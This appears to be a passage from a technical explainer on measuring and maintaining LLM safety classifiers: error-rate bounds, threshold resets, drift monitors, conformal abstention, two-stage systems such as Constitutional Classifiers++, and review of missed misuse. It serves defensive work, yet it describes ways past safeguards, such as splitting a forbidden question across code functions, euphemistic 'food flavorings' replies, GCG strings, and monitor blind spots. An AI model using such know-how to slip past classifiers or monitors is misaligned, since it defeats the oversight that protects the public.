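In practice, a team should plan to test more than 3,000 requests. A classifier whose true rate of false alarms is 0.05% meets the 0.1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 requests without a false alarm. With one false alarm in n requests, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the test would need about 4,700 requests to bring the bound down to 0.1%. In 20,000 requests, this classifier would raise about 10 false alarms, and the bound would be about 0.085%.

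*BACGUARD* (2026), a paper on a guard for web applications, reports no blocks in 1,732 harmless requests and an upper bound of 0.22% on the rate of wrongly blocked requests. The formula gives 0.17%, while the higher figure matches a common two-sided method that is slightly stricter. The calculation assumes independent draws from the traffic of interest, but these requests came from a traffic generator, and simulated requests can all lack the same awkward case. Real requests aren't fully independent either if many come from the same few users.

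The formula works for misses too, but harmful requests are harder to collect. At a base rate of 0.1%, a team would have to read about 300,000 requests from ordinary traffic to find 300 harmful ones, so most estimates of under-blocking come from attacks written for the purpose.

Error rates for small groups within a large test are also uncertain. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) notes that one of its false-positive rates rests on 26 harmless examples. Even if the classifier flagged none of them, the true rate could still be 11%. Error rates also depend on how a paper combines its test sets. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's classifier misses 15.6% of harmful inputs when all the sets are pooled, and 18.4% when each group of sets counts equally.

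### Reporting two classifiers side by side

Two classifiers' rates of missed attacks can be compared fairly only if both block about the same share of harmless inputs. Shang and colleagues point out that their comparison of guards under two blocking rules doesn't generally meet this condition. It does for unfamiliar scenarios under the normal rule, where both trained guards blocked 5.9% of harmless tasks.

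A useful report would therefore first set each threshold on one sample of ordinary traffic, then measure errors on another. It would also state who labelled the inputs and how many training runs the figures cover. The table below does this for two invented classifiers, with both thresholds set to block 0.1% of ordinary harmless requests:

| Test inputs | Number | Error | Classifier A | Classifier B |
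|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless requests | 20,000 | blocked | 0.10% | 0.09% |
| Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | 1,000 | blocked | 6% | 11% |
| Harmless training inputs | 1,000 | blocked | 2% | 5% |
| Harmful inputs from its own attacker | 1,000 | passed | 4% | 12% |
| Plain harmful requests | 500 | passed | 5% | 6% |
| Held-out automated attacks | 1,000 | passed | 31% | 19% |
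| Worst type among those attacks | 100 | passed | 85% | 40% |
| Attacks written by people | 300 | passed | 38% | 24% |

Classifier A misses a third as many of its own attacker's inputs as B does. But its under-blocking gap on held-out automated attacks is 27 percentage points, compared with 7 for B, and it lets through more attacks than B from every outside source. B wrongly blocks nearly twice as many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones as A does, so a service whose users often send such requests might still prefer A.

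## Corrections made after training

The operator of Classifier A could catch more attacks without retraining it by lowering its threshold, but this would also block more harmless requests. An operator can also let the system abstain when traffic changes, or put a second classifier behind the first. These measures don't change what the first classifier has learned, so if it can't tell a certain kind of harmful request from harmless ones, it needs new training examples. These can come from the service's own errors, without another round of self-play.

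### Resetting the threshold

To reset a threshold, the operator scores a sample of recent requests and sorts the scores. With 100,000 requests and a target of blocking 0.1%, the new threshold is the 100th-highest score. The operator doesn't have to label the sample, because when nearly all requests are harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than the share of requests the classifier blocks. The operator also doesn't have to correct the scores for training data that had a much larger share of harmful requests than real traffic.

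The price of fewer false blocks is more misses. New types of attack often score lower than familiar ones, so a higher threshold may let through more of them, as in this invented example:

| Threshold | Ordinary harmless requests blocked | Familiar attacks caught | New types of attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 96% | 70% |
| 0.90 | 0.1% | 88% | 45% |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 60% | 15% |

On a service with a million harmless requests a day, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 avoids 9,000 false blocks a day. It also lowers the detection rate by 8 percentage points for familiar types of attack and by 25 for new ones.

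No threshold can separate inputs that have the same score. Suppose a classifier gives 0.8 to both a parent's long request for a bedtime story and a request for bomb-making instructions disguised as one. A threshold of 0.7 blocks both, and a threshold of 0.9 allows both. Resetting the threshold helps most when the missed attacks score only slightly below it, as most SAA prompts did with MTK on Llama 2.

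Automatic resets can also let more harmful requests through when their number rises. Suppose the operator resets the threshold every week so that the classifier always blocks 1,000 of that week's million requests. If harmful requests jump from 500 to 5,000 in one week, the classifier can stop at most a fifth of them, however well it recognises them. It is safer to keep the threshold fixed until someone has found out why the scores changed.

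An operator can also make false blocks less disruptive. CyberScoop reported that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's safeguards sometimes flagged normal content, but users could continue an interrupted conversation with the older Sonnet 4. If the alternative model makes a false block a tenth as bad as a miss instead of equally bad, the earlier formula for the cut-off lowers it from a 50% probability of harm to about 9%.

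Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than earlier models. Its classifiers block requests inside the margin, including some harmless ones. The day after the model's announcement, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The same question soon got a normal answer. Anthropic may have changed the threshold or the classifier itself.

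### Detecting a change in the scores

A threshold that suits one month's traffic may not suit the next month's. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that looks for such changes without any labels. It works as follows:

1. Store the classifier's scores on the first 100 or 200 requests as a reference.
2. Keep the same number of the most recent scores, and drop the oldest one whenever a new one arrives.
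3. For every possible score x, compare the share of recent scores at or below x with the share of reference scores at or below x. The largest difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D.
4. Raise an alarm if D exceeds a limit.

If 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are at or below 0.1, D is at least 0.30. To choose the limit, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

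The experiment used four classifiers: two small ones based on the DeBERTa model, Llama Guard 3, and Google's ShieldGemma. Leong doesn't describe any of them as trained by self-play. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind. The five kinds were paraphrases of harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (a mixed form of English spoken in Singapore), long texts containing a harmful passage, published jailbreaks, and prompts with GCG's attack strings.

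In 86.8% of the 800 runs, the monitor raised its alarm after the change and raised none on a matching harmless stream. With a window of 100 scores, it detected the change after about 40 prompts on average. The delay depended on both the classifier and the change. Averaged over both window sizes, detection with Llama Guard took 70 prompts for paraphrases and 28 for GCG strings, while detection with the main DeBERTa classifier took 28 for paraphrases and 37 for GCG strings.

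These conditions were favourable because the streams switched abruptly from harmless to mostly harmful prompts, which rarely happens on a real service. In a separate simulation, the changed prompts had to make up 20% of the stream before the monitor detected them at least 80% of the time. A method called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations, needed only 4%, but took about 930 prompts to detect the change. If harmful requests rose from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, they would still be well below both levels.

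False alarms would also be frequent on a large service. The monitor raised a false alarm on 2.0% to 9.5% of harmless streams of 500 prompts, depending on the classifier. At those rates, a service that monitored a million requests a day in batches of 500 would get 40 to 190 false alarms a day.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the new inputs are harmful. For DeBERTa, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from a mix of five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations. Leong recommends using representative traffic to set the alarm threshold. In the long-text condition, the test program cut every text to 1,000 characters, leaving only harmless filler in two thirds of the examples. The monitor raised alarms on those streams too.

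Missed changes are the more serious failure for under-blocking. Leong streamed 22 prompts that had fooled DeBERTa, and DeBERTa's monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. A monitor that uses only the scores can't distinguish a low-scoring attack from ordinary traffic. Llama Guard, which the attacks weren't designed to fool, gave most of the 22 prompts high scores, but its monitor raised the alarm in only 14 of 40 runs.

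### Conformal adaptation

After an alarm, the operator could let the classifier abstain on doubtful inputs, for example by sending them to a human reviewer. Conformal prediction is a way to choose which inputs count as doubtful. It gives each input a set of plausible labels and tries to make the set contain the true label at least 90% of the time. The share of inputs for which it does is called coverage. The basic version has four steps:

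1. Take n examples with known labels, called the calibration set. For each one, compute its error, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
2. Sort the errors and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 300 examples, this is the 271st smallest. Call it q.
3. For a new input, include each label whose error would be at most q.
4. If the set contains exactly one label, use it. If it contains both or neither, abstain.

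Suppose q is 0.3. An input with a 90% probability of harm gets only the label "harmful", because the errors for the two labels are 0.1 and 0.9. An input with a 60% probability of harm has errors of 0.4 and 0.6, both above q, so it gets neither label and the system abstains.

The 90% coverage holds if the new input and the calibration examples come from the same source in random order. A change in traffic breaks this condition. The weighted version is meant to correct for this by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble recent traffic. If role-plays are now twice as common as in the calibration set, each role-play in that set should count twice. Leong estimated the weights by training a simple model on the classifier's internal representations to tell calibration inputs from recent ones. The new q is the smallest error for which examples with that error or less make up at least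 90% of the total weight.

This method needs no new labels, but it assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed, not the label any given input would have. It also requires accurate weights. Leong's implementation limits weights to between 0.1 and 10 and simplifies the formula, so it doesn't guarantee 90% coverage even if the assumption holds and the original weights are accurate.

Before the change, coverage was between 88% and 91.5%. The next table shows how many percentage points each classifier lost when the traffic changed and how many it regained through weighting. "Text-Moderation" is the second DeBERTa classifier, which started from an existing moderation model.

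| Classifier | Lost, jailbreaks | Regained | Lost, paraphrases | Regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 8.5 | 16.0 | 51.5 | 39.0 |
| Text-Moderation | 9.0 | 2.0 | 51.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 35.0 | 2.0 | 71.5 | 1.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 22.5 | 7.5 | 72.5 | 0.5 |

Weighting worked only for DeBERTa, and even there it regained just 2 of the 32.5 points lost on GCG prompts. Each text was represented by between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and there were only a few hundred texts, so the simple model could separate old texts from new ones perfectly. It therefore scored every calibration example as completely unlike recent traffic and gave them all the minimum weight. Equal weights leave q almost unchanged, and the system does not indicate that the correction has failed.

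Compressing each representation to 32 numbers solved this problem on the published jailbreaks. Coverage reached 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the correction failed again for both classifiers. Leong didn't measure how compression affected coverage for the other kinds of change.

The coverage figures need careful interpretation. All the calibration examples were harmless, and Leong labelled every later example harmful, so the test broke the assumption that only the mix of inputs changes. A manual check found that about 14% to 20% of the paraphrases were refusals by the model that was supposed to write them, so some of those labels were wrong. Leong also didn't measure how often the system abstained, which matters because a system can reach full coverage without making any decisions if it gives both labels to every input.

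Conformal adaptation also can't separate harmful prompts from ordinary requests if the classifier gives them similar scores. If a harmful prompt has a score of 0.01, its prediction set includes "harmful" only if the threshold q is at least 0.99. At that threshold, nearly every ordinary request gets both labels, so the system would abstain on almost everything.

### Adding a second stage

A second classifier can supply information that the first one lacks. In a two-stage system, the first classifier reads every input and passes suspicious ones to the second, which makes the final decision. Since the first stage doesn't block anything, its threshold can be low.

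Suppose the first stage flags 5% of harmless inputs and 98% of harmful ones, and the second confirms 2% and 95% of those. Then the whole system blocks

- 5% × 2% = 0.1% of harmless inputs
- 98% × 95% = 93.1% of harmful inputs

Out of a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, the second stage checks 50,930 and blocks 1,930, of which 931 are harmful and 999 are harmless. The single classifier in the earlier base-rate example caught 19 more harmful requests but blocked 9,990 harmless ones.

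The arrangement also uses little compute. If the second classifier uses 20 times as much compute per request as the first, the system uses about twice as much as the first classifier alone, and about a tenth as much as running the second classifier on every request.

The second stage's rates apply only to inputs the first stage flagged. These are harder than average, so a team can't estimate the rates by testing the second classifier on ordinary requests. Suppose the first stage flags 5% of harmless inputs. If both classifiers are triggered by the same alarming words, the second might confirm 40% of those false alarms, and the system would block 2% of harmless inputs. The second stage also can't catch attacks that the first stage passes. If the first flags only 60% of a new type of attack, the system can catch at most 60% of it, and would catch 57% if the second stage confirms its usual 95%.

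A language model that reasons before it answers could serve as the second stage, but it needs enough tokens to finish. Leong found that OpenAI's o3 returned a valid safety score for half of a set of simple harmless prompts with a limit of 46 tokens. It needed a limit of 117 to do the same for harmful prompts with GCG strings. Those prompts were also longer, so the difference may not be due to harmfulness. If an operator's software treats a missing score as safe, a limit between these values lets attacks through while the system seems to work in tests on harmless prompts.

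### Constitutional Classifiers++

The best-documented two-stage system in use is Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic described in January 2026. Like its predecessor, it protects against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained it without self-play, using synthetic examples generated from written rules.

Anthropic redesigned the system because testers had found two ways around the earlier version, which judged requests and replies separately. They could scatter a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and ask Claude to reassemble it, or have Claude call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" in its reply. The new "exchange classifier" reads the reply together with the request, which makes both tricks harder to use. Anthropic set the classifier's threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of WildChat's conversations.

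In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe that reads Claude's internal activations as Claude writes. This adds little computation because Claude computes the activations anyway. If the probe flags an exchange, the second stage combines a probe's score with a separate classifier's score. The combination works better than either alone, which suggests that they make different mistakes.

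Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment, where it judged real traffic without acting on its judgements, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts flags on all traffic, which would include any harmful exchanges. The false-positive rate is therefore at most about 0.05%. The system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first Constitutional Classifiers.

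Human testers spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which Anthropic defines as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that worked on all eight. The table compares this result with those of the earlier designs:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
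|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two stages, without probes | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

One success is too few to show that the final system is safer than the earlier two-stage version without probes, and the payments and questions differed between tests. Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme found some with a lot of effort and automated tools. A low success rate in one group of testers therefore doesn't rule out success by a more skilled group.

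### Returning errors to training

When a classifier can't distinguish two kinds of request, someone has to find examples, label them and add them to its training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company used what its investigators learned from real misuse to strengthen its safeguards. Harmful requests that a classifier let through are much harder to find than blocked requests, which are easy to review because the system has already flagged them.

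In the base-rate example with a single classifier, the classifier let through 50 harmful requests and about 989,000 harmless ones. Reviewers who read 10,000 of these at random would find a harmful request at most about half the time. If a second detector, too slow or too error-prone to block anything, flagged 80% of the harmful requests that got through and 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers would read about 9,930 requests and find 40 harmful ones.

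A second detector helps only if it catches inputs that the first one misses. Leong compared classifiers on 49 prompts with GCG strings that DeBERTa had scored as safe. Llama Guard flagged 37 of them, and Text-Moderation flagged 46, even though it has the same architecture as DeBERTa. Different training may therefore be enough against attacks aimed at one model. An attacker who knows about both detectors is harder to catch. In one test, an attacker with full access to two related classifiers got both scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts.

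A general language model is another candidate for the second detector. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that specialised supervision systems performed poorly in its tests of commercial products. It treats misuse detection as a general ability to tell harmful from harmless content, even when the content is convoluted.

After Claude writes a reply, Anthropic uses a hidden instruction to have it assess the whole conversation and record the kind of harm, if any, and its priority. The system, called self-assessment, has run since June 2026, and Anthropic described it publicly in October. It flags conversations for later review and doesn't block them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that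 may involve harmful activity*.

The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, not the share of all misuse that the system finds. Both may miss the same conversations, and the more expensive classifier may be wrong about some of those it flags. But self-assessment finds complex misuse that conventional safeguards overlook, according to Prothom Alo's Bengali report *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*. In August, self-assessment flagged more than 100,000 cases of child sexual abuse material or similar content linked to a single customer. In a separate test, Anthropic removed certain examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the system's training data, and the system still caught 90% of them.

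Self-assessment is much weaker against people who try to evade it. ABP Live reported in Hindi that attackers got past it 54% of the time in an internal cybersecurity test where it was the only safeguard. This matters less for a review system than for one that blocks, but the errors a review system finds will include too few of the cleverest attacks.

Reviewers should also read a small random sample of requests that neither detector flagged. To estimate how many harmful requests got through, they can divide the number they find in each group by the fraction of that group they read, then add the results. Suppose they read one in ten flagged requests and find four harmful ones, and read one in 10,000 unflagged requests and find one. The estimate is 4 × 10 + 1 × 10,000 = 10,040. Nearly all of that total comes from a single request, so the team should read more unflagged requests before relying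 on it.

After review, the team adds the labelled errors to the training data and retrains the classifier. It should keep some errors for testing, with each customer's errors all in either the training set or the test set. If one customer's 100,000 examples were split between the two, the new classifier could do well on the test by recognising that customer's style. Limiting the number of examples per customer would also keep any one customer from dominating the training data.

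The team then sets the new classifier's threshold using recent ordinary traffic and compares it with the old classifier on the same tests. It should release the new classifier only if the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic and the false-negative rate on held-out attacks stay within their limits. The tests should include old attacks, because learning a new type of attack can weaken detection of others, as Tehabsim and colleagues saw with MTK.

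### Biases in what users send back

Errors found in use come from a non-random sample of users and requests. If the classifier blocks someone's harmless request, that person may leave the service and stop sending the requests that would have revealed the problem. Suppose nurses send 2% of a service's harmless requests, and the classifier blocks 20% of theirs but 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate is 0.89%. If half of the nurses leave, the overall rate falls to 0.70%, although the classifier hasn't improved.

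Regular threshold resets can make this worse. The nurses' requests had high scores, so when nurses leave, fewer requests reach the threshold. To keep blocking the same share of traffic, the operator has to lower the threshold, and the classifier then blocks more requests from the remaining nurses and from other users. A fixed set of requests from such groups, collected before they leave, would reveal the problem because it doesn't shrink as users leave.

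Some users reword a blocked request until it passes. Reviewers who read only the final version will think the classifier handled the request correctly, so they should also read the blocked versions. Rewording doesn't prove that the block was a mistake, though, because attackers reword their requests too.

Complaints are also a biased sample. People who depend on the service for work have more reason to complain than those who asked out of curiosity. If the team accepts complaints without review, attackers can report correct blocks as mistakes and teach the classifier to allow their requests. Reviewers can also introduce errors by deferring to the classifier's score on borderline cases. To reduce these errors, the team can hide the score and have two people review some requests independently.

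An operator that relies on its classifiers' logs to find errors can't find any in traffic that was never logged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on about 133 million exchanges from its human-feedback platforms. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.
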